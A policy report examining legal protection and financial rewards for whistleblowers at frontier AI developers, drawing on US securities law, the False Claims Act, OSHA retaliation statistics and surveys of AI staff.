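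They describe such a right as unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees already have one in many cases. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, learned that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save on hotels, although it had just warned of a possible hijacking. He told a reporter, members of Congress protested, and the government reversed its decision within a day. It later dismissed him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court rejected its argument that a law had specifically prohibited his disclosure. The case shows how effective publicity can be, but it is a weaker precedent for AI, because a disclosure about an AI system could reveal how to build a weapon, a risk that MacLean's did not carry.

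Companies mainly object that "danger" is too vague. Researchers disagree about which models are dangerous, and an employee who expected to be fired for poor performance could file a report to make firing her harder. *Murray* adds to this worry because she wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to punish her. Employers can partly protect themselves by recording performance problems as they arise, since a warning letter that predates the report is good evidence that the company would have fired her anyway.

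Courts have also made the standard less vague. When federal employees report a danger, judges consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues note that the courts haven't required a catastrophe. In 2010 a federal appeals court sided with Teresa Chambers, the head of the US Park Police, who had told a newspaper that a shortage of officers was leading to more accidents on a busy road. A general fear that AI will one day escape human control would probably fail this test, and Bullock and Arnold expect highly speculative warnings to fail under the bill too. The engineer in the table, by contrast, could name the model, the release date and the kind of system at risk.

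The worry about leaks has more force, mainly because the bill lets workers report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices differ greatly in how well they protect sensitive files. Neither side discusses this risk much. A report might contain the prompts that make a model attack a hospital, and the bill doesn't create a secure office to receive such material. The bill wouldn't encourage leaks to the press or a competitor, because companies can still punish staff for those.

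The bill also leaves whistleblowers at legal risk. It protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and the 2016 exception for trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If an employee sent confidential test results to a regulator to warn of a lawful danger, the company could argue that she had misused a trade secret and so hadn't acted lawfully. A court might reject this argument because accepting it would defeat the bill's purpose, but she couldn't be sure of that when she reported. Congress could remove the risk by extending the exception to reports of lawful dangers and naming an office equipped to keep them confidential.

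### Progress in Congress

The bill has supporters in both parties but has made little progress. BillTrack50, a legislative database, lists seven Senate sponsors and shows no action since the day Grassley introduced the bill, when it was referred to a committee.

In June 2026 the bill's sponsors tried to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill, which legislators often use to carry other measures because Congress passes it every year. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that Grassley and Coons submitted amendment 6115 to the Senate's defence bill on 24 June and that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which meant only that senators could take it up later. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to the original bill's, and thought it gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

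Negotiators released a final defence bill on 8 December. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), it is based on the version the committee reported on 16 June and the one the House passed on 22 July. The committee had finished its version eight days before Grassley and Coons submitted their amendment, so the amendment would have needed another route into the final bill.

It is unclear whether the negotiators kept the amendment. The committee's announcement doesn't mention it. The bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions, including ones on diplomacy, intelligence, water projects and forests. None has a title that refers to AI or whistleblowers, but the division called "Other Matters" could contain the amendment. If the negotiators left it out and Congress doesn't pass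 the original whistleblower bill separately, the whistleblower bill will expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

A broader proposal could change what workers have to report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, combines whistleblower protections with rules on transparency and independent checks for frontier AI. It would also pre-empt some state laws, meaning federal rules would override them. Obernolte, who published the draft, led an earlier attempt at pre-emption in 2025.

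Federal pre-emption could weaken whistleblower protection without changing any whistleblower statute. If Congress displaced SB 53's safety duties, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would remain in force, but an accountant who noticed that her company had skipped a promised safety test would have no violation to report. A federal right to report dangers would not fully replace this protection, because she can see that nobody paid for a test much more easily than she can judge whether the model is dangerous. She would also need a federal law requiring companies to keep such promises.

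## Paying for tips and banning silencing agreements: the model from securities law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give a dismissed engineer her job back and twice her lost pay. American securities law also pays people for good information, lets them report anonymously, and punishes companies that try to keep them quiet. AI laws have adopted some of these measures, but none of them pays people for reports.

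### Why a remedy after dismissal may not be enough

Suppose the engineer earned $557,000 a year, the median for engineers at Anthropic mentioned earlier, and wins her case two years after her dismissal. If back pay includes shares, she gets about $2.2 million. But only a few companies train frontier models, and their managers often know one another. If none of them will hire her and she spends the next 15 years in a job paying $200,000, she loses nearly $5.4 million. A court can order her old employer to rehire her, but she may then have to work for the people she accused.

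Congress had this problem in mind when it set up a reward programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. The Senate committee that drafted the law wrote that people who tell the truth risk "career suicide", so the law should reward them amply (quoted in Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*).

A reward also makes it easier for a whistleblower to find a lawyer, who can take a share of it instead of charging by the hour. The lawyer can submit the report without naming the client, which makes it hard for her employer to identify and punish her. None of this helps an employee who believes her contract forbids her to contact the regulator, so the law also has to stop companies from writing such contracts.

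Some people at AI companies have spoken up without a reward, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million to keep his right to do so. But rewards are meant to persuade colleagues who saw the same things and kept quiet to report them.

### How the Dodd-Frank programme works

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, created the programme. A claim goes like this:

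1. The whistleblower tells the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. She must do so voluntarily, before the SEC asks her about it, and her information must be original, meaning that it comes from her own knowledge or analysis and the SEC doesn't already have it. She can stay anonymous if a lawyer files the report, but must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her.
2. The SEC decides whether to investigate. It must generally keep confidential anything that could reveal who she is, though a defendant may be entitled to some of it in court.
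3. If her information leads to a successful case with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and she has 90 days to claim an award.
4. The SEC awards between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. If several whistleblowers qualify, they share that amount.

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC raises an award if the information was important or the whistleblower helped investigators, and lowers it if she delayed unreasonably or took part in the wrongdoing. She doesn't have to tell her employer first, but doing so can raise her share. When the maximum award would be $5 million or less and none of the reasons for lowering it apply, the SEC starts from the full 30 per cent of the money collected. If a company pays $10 million, she can expect about $3 million. But she gets nothing if the company can't pay. In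 one 2025 case, the whistleblower qualified for an award, but the SEC had collected no money.

The SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to 30 September 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The year before, it awarded just over $60 million to 48 people. A few people receive most of the money, so the averages are misleading. Wang calculated in August that three people had received nearly 90 per cent of the $88 million awarded so far that year, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. In 2023 the SEC gave one person $279 million, more than it awarded in the whole of the following fiscal year.

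The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It denied awards to 275 people that year. Most claims and tips therefore earn nothing, although the awards and denials in any year mostly concern tips from earlier years.

Awards also depend on how much the regulator fines companies. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in its latest fiscal year. Even if it collected all of that and every case began with a tip, the awards could not exceed $329 million.

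### Reporting to the regulator first: *Digital Realty v. Somers*

Dodd-Frank also protects whistleblowers from retaliation. It lets workers sue for double back pay directly in federal court, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley requires them to complain to the Labor Department first. The Supreme Court decided who qualifies for Dodd-Frank's protection in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018).

Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations. The company dismissed him soon afterwards, and he missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, and he hadn't contacted the agency.

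The ruling follows the words of the statute, but it is awkward for companies that want to hear about problems first, because an employee who tells only her manager has less protection than one who goes straight to the government. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) suggests that the ruling partly caused that year's rise in tips.

The gap is wider at a private company, because Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers publicly traded companies and their contractors. If an engineer at a private AI developer tells her manager that the company is lying to investors, and he fires her that afternoon, she may have no claim under either federal law. California's section 1102.5 would still protect her. The proposed federal AI act would avoid the problem by covering internal reports.

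### Banning attempts to silence people

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting it about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first used the rule in 2015, against KBR, an engineering company. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that it could discipline them for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had stopped from reporting to it, but KBR still had to pay $130,000, change the wording and try to contact people who had signed the statement.

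The SEC has brought many cases like this (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). In 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency on their own initiative. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up their right to a whistleblower award.

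Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar rule to the AI bill. As drafted, the bill makes a silencing agreement unenforceable against a protected report, but this only helps employees who know about it and are willing to rely on it. Under a rule like 21F-17, the company would break the law by using the agreement, even if nobody ever tested it. This seems the easiest part of securities law to copy, because it doesn't depend on fines and an investigator can usually find the violation by reading the contract.

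### The complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports. This was a separate complaint from the dispute over vested equity, although some of the same contracts were involved. National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) lists four allegations:

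- The promises not to criticise OpenAI had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret, even though the agreements broke the law.
- Staff had to give up whistleblower awards.

If the contracts say this, the complaint looks strong. The second allegation resembles the KBR case, and the fourth resembles the Monolith case.

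In August 2024, Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI to ask how often employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities, and whether the company had agreed. Such requests would show that staff understood their contracts to require permission. According to Press Herald (2024), OpenAI replied publicly that it had already corrected its documents and that its policy protects employees' right to go to any government agency.

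The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any penalty or finding over the agreements. That doesn't show it cleared OpenAI, since it usually investigates in private and doesn't have to announce when it drops a case. OpenAI's corrections don't rule out a penalty either, because the SEC penalized KBR, which also corrected its wording. The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so for agreements from early 2024 it could still do so until early 2029.

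Even if the SEC acted, the whistleblowers might receive nothing. KBR and Monolith both paid far less than the $1 million needed for an award.

### Suing on the government's behalf

Under Dodd-Frank, if the SEC ignores a good tip, the whistleblower can't bring the case herself and collect an award. The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets whistleblowers do this when somebody defrauds the federal government.

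The whistleblower files a lawsuit in the government's name and gives the Justice Department her evidence. The court keeps the case secret for at least 60 days, and often for years, while the department investigates. If the department takes over the case and wins, she normally gets 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered. If it declines, she can pursue the case alone and get 25 to 30 per cent if she wins. A defendant who loses generally owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

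Suppose a developer sells the Pentagon a model for $10 million after falsely certifying that outside experts had tested it. If the certification was essential to the sale and the model was worthless without the test, the company could owe $30 million. The employee who exposed the false certification would get $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the government took over the case. This kind of reward is already available to employees of AI developers, but only when the government is a customer.

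Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, credits whistleblowers with nearly $53 billion, about 70 per cent of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. This shows how much the government relies on whistleblowers' lawsuits, but not how many of the frauds it would have found without them.

Private enforcement also has opponents. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that it is unconstitutional to let private people use the government's power to sue, although several appeals courts had disagreed. Private enforcement could also be a poor fit for AI safety, because a lawyer working for a share of the money would choose the cases that pay best, which may not involve the most dangerous models.

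### Do rewards bring better information or more false claims?

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act offers rewards because companies bill the government, and 14 per cent elsewhere. Rewards are a plausible explanation, but false bills may also be easier for hospital staff to spot than false accounts are for engineers. The study also can't show how many false accusations rewards attract, because it included only cases serious enough to count as alleged frauds.

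Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos addressed false accusations more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). They found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits under the False Claims Act, and that the government joined a higher share of them and a higher share ended in a settlement. If the extra lawsuits had mostly been worthless, both shares should have fallen. Companies sometimes settle weak cases to save legal costs, so the government's decisions to join are better evidence than the settlements.

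British regulators were more sceptical. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority looked at the American programmes in 2014 and found no evidence that payments had increased the number or quality of reports, though the SEC's programme was then only three years old.

The SEC's figures don't show whether larger awards bring in more tips. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* counts about 11,000 tips in each of fiscal 2023 and 2024, excluding the thousands sent by two people. By the same method, there were about 15,000 in 2025. Total awards fell from $600 million to $60 million over those three years. Money could still have motivated the tips, since few employees follow the SEC's annual totals and the rest may remember only the $279 million award.

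The studies suggest that rewards bring out reports of real fraud, and there is more evidence for this than for a flood of false reports. They give less guidance about AI, because a regulator can check a suspicious invoice against a bank account, but experts may disagree for years about whether a model is dangerous. The 12,000 tips sent by two people also show that an AI office would need a quick way to set aside hopeless reports. The SEC can ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five in 2025.

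### What a report about AI would pay

Under the securities law model, the researcher would get no award for reporting a danger that breaks no law. If an AI model helps people make biological weapons but releasing it is legal, there is no penalty to share. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect his report but doesn't offer an award. Luskin explains that Congress usually offers awards only once it has set standards for a whole industry, which it hasn't done for AI. Even some campaigners leave awards out of their proposals. The *National Law Review* article says that whistleblower complaints should be "welcomed and rewarded", but it doesn't include payment among its seven essentials for an AI bill.

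A violation of SB 53 wouldn't pay much either. The SEC's programme doesn't cover California's AI law, but applying its formula shows how small the rewards would be:

| Penalty, if collected in full | 10 per cent | 30 per cent | Large enough for an award? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, the most for one violation of SB 53 | $100,000 | $300,000 | No, it must exceed $1 million |
| $3 million, the most for a repeat violation of New York's RAISE Act | $300,000 | $900,000 | Yes |
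| $7 million, for seven SB 53 violations in one case | $700,000 | $2.1 million | Yes |
| $500 million, or 1 per cent of a $50 billion revenue | $50 million | $150 million | Yes |

An engineer with $2 million in shares at stake, as Kokotajlo had, would break even only if the penalty were about $6.7 million and her award were 30 per cent of it, or $20 million if her award were 10 per cent. She also can't be sure that anyone will act on her report. If she expects to lose her shares either way and sees a one-in-five chance of an award, the penalty would have to be about $33 million even at 30 per cent.

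Larger penalties would fix this for violations. The 1 per cent in the table is the maximum that Gitau and colleagues propose for retaliation, and legislators could set a similar maximum for breaking a safety promise. Lowering the $1 million threshold would also help, but less, because 30 per cent of a small fine is a small reward.

US car safety law suggests a way to reward people who report dangers. Since 2015 it has offered whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million. In 2021 the US road safety regulator awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported faulty engines in Hyundai and Kia cars. The regulator had penalised the companies for recalling the cars too slowly and giving it inaccurate information. Legislators hadn't needed to foresee that fault, because the law already required carmakers to report and fix safety defects.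 An AI law could likewise require developers to tell a regulator within days when tests show a serious danger. Hiding the result would then be a violation, and a whistleblower who reported it could receive a share of the penalty.

If the company reported the danger promptly and released the model anyway, there would still be no fine to share. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for information that led a developer to change or withdraw a model. It would need experts who could tell a real danger from an exaggerated one, and would have to avoid paying people who had helped create the danger. Gitau and colleagues mention the simpler option of letting a whistleblower's shares vest early. This would replace what an engineer stands to lose without making her rich, and it seems better suited to AI than a percentage of a fine.

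Legislators would also have to decide whether safety staff can receive rewards for tips. The SEC generally doesn't reward compliance officers and internal auditors for what they learn at work, although there are exceptions, such as when they told their superiors at least 120 days earlier. By contrast, safety staff are the main people SB 53 protects when they report a catastrophic risk. An AI reward programme that copied the SEC's exclusion could leave out the people who know most about the risks.

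Paying for tips could also make it harder to keep dangerous information secure. An anonymous report has to go through a private lawyer, whose office may be a poor place to keep instructions for making a weapon. A programme for AI would need to let the lawyer describe the danger and leave the sensitive files for a secure government office to collect.

### When a safety statement misleads investors

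Some reports about AI safety could qualify for an SEC award today. Securities fraud covers false or misleading statements, made in connection with buying or selling shares, about something a reasonable investor would consider important. Usually, the company must have known the statements were misleading or been reckless about whether they were. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2018, for example, the SEC accused the blood-testing company Theranos of raising more than $700 million with false claims about its technology.

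The SEC has already investigated a private AI developer. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid", the SEC looked into whether the company had misled investors. The American Bankruptcy Institute carried a report that officials had asked some senior staff to preserve documents. One person familiar with the investigation said the SEC hadn't identified any particular statement by Altman as misleading. The outcome doesn't appear to be public.

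Suppose a developer is raising money. Its exact words would matter a great deal:

| What it tells investors | What it knows | Could this be securities fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is our highest priority | It cut the testing time in half | Probably not, because the claim is too vague |
| Outside experts test every model before release | It skipped the test for its newest model | Yes, if investors would care |
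| Thieves could one day steal our models | They already have | Yes |
| We believe our new model is safe | Its own tests found that the model helps people make weapons | Yes, if executives don't believe it or omit facts that undercut it |
| Nothing about the danger | The same test results | Usually not, unless silence makes another statement misleading or a rule requires disclosure |

The third row resembles a real case. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of people's data as a possibility when it knew the misuse had already happened. An award of 10 to 30 per cent of that would be $10 million to $30 million, which is enough to rival the value of an AI engineer's shares.

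The last row changes when a company goes public, because the registration statement it files before selling shares must describe the main risks to investors. Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June. OpenAI disclosed its own filing a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Once either company's shares are publicly traded, Sarbanes-Oxley will also protect employees who report suspected securities fraud to their managers.

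This gives safety staff a reason to read what their employer tells investors. If the researcher's company falsely told investors that its tests had found no serious biological risk, he could report the statement to the SEC anonymously and might receive an award. The SEC could fine the company and return money to investors, but it could not take the model off the market. If the company described the danger accurately, he would have no fraud to report, and the company could sell both its shares and the model.

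## Whether whistleblower protection works

The four approaches to whistleblowing rest on different assumptions about how people behave. AI developers expect staff to use internal channels. Supporters of a defined list worry that a looser law would bring false alarms, while supporters of the federal bill think people who could give good warnings stay silent because no law protects them. Supporters of rewards doubt that protection alone persuades many people to take the risk. The AI laws are too new to have tested these assumptions, so most of the evidence comes from accounting fraud and workplace safety.

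### What happens to retaliation complaints

Under about 25 federal laws, workers whose employers punish them for making a report can complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. Engineers would probably file complaints there too if Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The table shows OSHA's combined results for fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

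| Law | Outcomes | OSHA ruled for the worker | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Worker moved the case to federal court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley (securities fraud) | 803 | 9 (1%) | 156 (19%) | 466 (58%) | 83 (10%) | 89 (11%) |
| Airline safety | 484 | 13 (3%) | 81 (17%) | 330 (68%) | 60 (12%) | 0 |
| Nuclear safety | 159 | 2 (1%) | 43 (27%) | 91 (57%) | 17 (11%) | 6 (4%) |
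| All the laws OSHA enforces | 19,003 | 203 (1%) | 4,570 (24%) | 10,808 (57%) | 3,097 (16%) | 325 (2%) |

Workers almost never get a ruling in their favour, but about a quarter get a settlement. OSHA counts settlements as good outcomes for the worker, though its figures don't show whether she got her job back or only a month's pay. The airline row is relevant because the AI bill borrows its procedure from the airline statute. Sarbanes-Oxley lets a worker take a slow case to federal court, as the bill would, and one in nine Sarbanes-Oxley complainants did so. OSHA's figures leave out the results of those court cases, so some of these workers may have done much better than the table suggests.

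Sarbanes-Oxley had a worse start. In 2010 Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who helped write it, objected that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Gitau and colleagues explain that many failed because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the public company. Large companies do much of their business through subsidiaries, so an accountant who reported fraud in a public company's books could lose her case because a subsidiary employed her. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries that year.

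The dismissal rate fell only slightly, from over 62 per cent before the amendment to 58 per cent in 2018 to 2023. That doesn't show that the amendment failed, because Congress also doubled the time for filing a complaint from 90 days to 180, which may have let in weaker cases, and nobody has published how many of the early dismissals were about subsidiaries alone. But the early record does show that a narrow definition can defeat many claims before anyone considers whether the employer retaliated. SB 53 could have the same problem, since a company can argue that an engineer wasn't a "covered employee".

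### What a low success rate can show

Suppose managers punish 100 people a year for making reports, and another 100 people who lost their jobs for ordinary reasons mistakenly complain of retaliation. If OSHA decides every case correctly, half the complaints succeed. Now suppose the law deters 90 of the 100 acts of retaliation. Only 10 real victims complain, alongside the same 100 mistaken people, so the success rate falls to 9 per cent even though the law has prevented most of the retaliation.

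The success rate would also be 9 per cent if the law deterred nobody and OSHA wrongly dismissed 82 of the 100 good claims. Readers can't use the published statistics to distinguish between these two very different cases.

There is some reason to suspect that OSHA misses good claims, since it has few staff to handle them. Ogletree, a law firm, reports that the fiscal 2026 budget request funded 114 whistleblower staff and expected them to complete 2,574 cases, or about 23 each. According to JD Supra, a proposal for 2027 would leave OSHA with 76 of those staff to handle complaints under its own workplace safety law, while other staff in the Labor Department would handle complaints under other laws. As of May 2026, the latest data on OSHA's statistics page were from 2023.

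Independent investigators could test this fairly by reinvestigating a random sample of dismissed complaints. If they agreed with OSHA nearly every time, the low rate would mostly reflect weak claims. Until somebody does this, the figures support only the conclusion that if an engineer speaks up and her employer punishes her, a settlement is the best she can realistically hope for from the Labor Department.

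### Does protection protect?

Many whistleblowers still suffer for reporting. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, and between 43 and 57 per cent suffered damage to their careers. The ranges allow for cases where the facts are unknown. Four of the 30 received death threats. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's (2010) study of 216 corporate frauds, 82 per cent of the employees whose names were public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

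Both figures probably overstate the danger. The 30 cases were drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers who succeeded in exposing something, and being dismissed helps make a whistleblower notable. An engineer who tells her manager about a fault, sees it fixed and keeps her job wouldn't appear on those lists.

More seriously, neither study compares workers whom a law protected with similar workers whom it didn't. The 30 cases date from 1978 to 2020 and fall under many different laws. They show that protection is often not enough, as supporters of rewards have always said, but not how much worse the whistleblowers would have fared without it. Researchers could find out by using tax records to track whistleblowers' earnings for five or ten years after they reported, in states with strong and weak laws. There would be few AI cases to study for a long time.

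Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues say almost no one can prove that OpenAI was retaliating when it dismissed the safety executive in January 2026. The contributing-factor standard was meant to address this problem, but the OSHA table suggests that it helps less than one would expect. Sarbanes-Oxley, the airline statute and the nuclear statute all use it, and OSHA still dismissed most complaints under each of them.

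### Do more people speak?

LawAI makes the usual case for protection, that banning retaliation is an efficient way to get people to come forward. Its guide to legislation adds that a new law may prompt reports from people whom an old one already protected, because they read about the new law in the news. If so, even a law that adds little legal protection could produce more reports.

Employees are worth encouraging to report fraud. They exposed 17 per cent of the frauds in the Dyck study, more than any other group, while the SEC exposed under 7 per cent (Whistleblowers Blog, 2010). The study also covers years before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which allows a rough test of the act's protections for whistleblowers. A 2007 version of the study found that people with an official duty to look for fraud, such as auditors and regulators, uncovered 35 per cent of the cases before the act and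 slightly more than half after it. The share uncovered by everyone else, including employees, therefore fell, whereas a surge in reporting by newly protected employees would be expected to raise it. But the act also put much more pressure on auditors, and if auditors find more frauds, everyone else's share falls even when employees report as often as before.

Better evidence comes from changes to unemployment benefits. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more safety complaints with OSHA when American states made these benefits more generous. The workers' legal protection had not changed, but losing a job had become less expensive. This suggests that people weigh the cost of retaliation, and that a law would lead to more reports if workers believed it would lower that cost. However, a few hundred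 dollars a week in benefits would make little difference to an engineer with $2 million in shares.

Potential whistleblowers face obstacles other than money. In the 30 case studies, fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act each held people back in over 40 per cent of cases. A ban on retaliation does not address that doubt. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that reducing what people stand to lose personally leads to more reports, but the effect of a legal ban by itself remains unproven.

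### What staff at AI companies know and believe

A law or a hotline can't influence people who have never heard of it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports whistleblowers, interviewed current and former staff and contractors of frontier developers. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a large share didn't know of or understand their company's reporting system. Some thought reporting would achieve nothing or might be a trap. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former employee said managers automatically learned who had taken the training on how to report.

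AIWI doesn't say how many people it spoke to or what "a large share" means, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a group that helps whistleblowers. The findings are still plausible, because a cautious employee has a reason to skip training on how the channel works if managers learn who has taken it.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, 54 per cent of them more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of blacklisting in the industry and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. It is unclear how many people answered or how the agency found them, so the percentages may not describe frontier developers. The question also covered concerns about "accuracy" and "capability" as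 well as safety, so someone who didn't mention that a demonstration was slightly flattering would count as having stayed silent.

AIWI and Coventry University are running a more careful survey, which asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops them from speaking up and which reporting channels they know about. Respondents are anonymous and don't have to name their employer. To weed out impostors, the organisers recruit through channels where AIWI can partly check who is answering, and they include trivial questions that only an insider would get right. They have published no results so far. Staff still choose whether to answer, and the most frightened may not.

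The companies could settle much of this by surveying all their staff and publishing the response rate. According to AIWI's ratings of six developers, only OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing policy, and none publishes how many reports it received or what became of them. In the Netherlands, by contrast, a 2024 study of 70 companies found that 54 per cent published such statistics. OpenAI's numbers for the months around October 2026 would be particularly interesting, because the three researchers it dismissed warned of a "chilling" effect on colleagues (Dent, 2026).

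### Internal channels and how companies behave

One large study supports the developers' case for internal reporting. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports by employees of over 1,000 publicly traded American companies. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the reporting systems (roughly the difference between an average company and one with more use than five in six) was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer lawsuits and 20.4 per cent lower settlements over the following three years, according to NAVEX Global (2018).

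NAVEX sells such systems, so it has an interest in the result, though the study appeared in a leading accounting journal. A harder problem is that busy hotlines may not have caused the fewer lawsuits, since the companies that had them were also older and more profitable. A well-run company might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, in which case installing a hotline at a badly run company would do little. Stubben and Welch draw a safer conclusion, that many reports don't necessarily mean many problems. Similarly, if nobody has used a company's safety hotline this year, it may be because employees don't trust it.

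A laboratory study, *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), tests reporting systems in organisations that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which it describes as the usual case. Such a system costs money and can make a company look compliant when misconduct is common. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a channel that delivers a warning to executives who have already decided on the release date.

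Outside complaints seem to change behaviour too. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017), Jaron Wilde used complaints to OSHA to identify companies whose employees had accused them of financial wrongdoing. Afterwards, these companies were less likely than similar ones to misreport their accounts and were less aggressive in avoiding tax. OSHA dismissed most such complaints, so a complaint may deter misconduct even when the worker loses her case. It is also possible that the companies were at their worst when the complaint arrived and would have improved anyway.

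Internal and external channels therefore both have some support, and whistleblowers mostly use them in sequence. Half of the 30 whistleblowers in the case studies made their first report externally, and over 80 per cent had reported externally by their last. In six publicly known AI cases, AIWI found that the person tried internal channels, then went outside the company, and some change at the company followed. Google, for example, set up a responsible AI unit after Timnit Gebru's departure over a research paper that executives had blocked. But cases that end well internally do not become public, so nobody can say how often internal reporting is enough.

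### False and harmful reports

Stronger protection could also encourage false reports. Economists have tested this in a laboratory, where volunteers played managers who could break the law, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who chose whether to investigate. Employees who did poor work had a reason to make a false report, because protection made them harder to dismiss. When employees needed only to believe that the manager had broken the law to be protected, true and false reports both increased. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate each report, which weakened the deterrent for managers. The problem was smaller when the law protected only employees whose accusations were supported by the facts.

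This is the best evidence for the business groups that wanted a "brightline threshold" in SB 53, but it has limits. Players in a laboratory risk only a few euros by lying, whereas a real engineer who falsely accuses her employer risks her reputation and her relationships with colleagues in a small industry. Real laws also require her belief to be reasonable, which puts them somewhere between the two versions in the experiment. The AI cases show a drawback of requiring proof, since a researcher may have to report before he can be sure. The studies of rewards described earlier also found little sign that paying whistleblowers led to more meritless lawsuits.

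OSHA decides whether an employer retaliated against a worker, and it can dismiss her complaint even if everything in her original report was true. Its dismissals therefore don't show whether whistleblowers' reports are accurate, although people sometimes cite them as if they did.

In 2022, New York stopped limiting whistleblower protection to cases where the employer had actually broken the law. If false reports are a serious problem, state agencies should since then have received many more reports that came to nothing. A researcher with access to the agencies' files could check this, preferably by comparing New York with a neighbouring state whose law did not change.

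Even a true report can do harm if it leaks dangerous prompts or trade secrets. None of these studies measures such leaks. Fraud research could hardly have done so, since leaking a forged invoice is embarrassing but not dangerous. The risk depends mainly on who receives a report and how they store it, so the useful figure would be the number of security breaches at the offices that receive reports, which those offices would have to disclose.

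### When no ledger proves the reporter right

When an employee reports fraud, the company may correct its accounts months or years later, which shows whether she was right. All the studies of fraud use such corrections to separate good reports from bad ones.

A warning about a future risk can be sound even if the disaster never happens. Suppose 20 engineers each warn about a different model, and each correctly estimates a 5 per cent chance of a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance that no disaster happens is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. More than a third of the time, 20 sound warnings would all look like false alarms. A company could cite that record to claim that its staff were hysterical, and its critics could not refute the claim from the outcomes.

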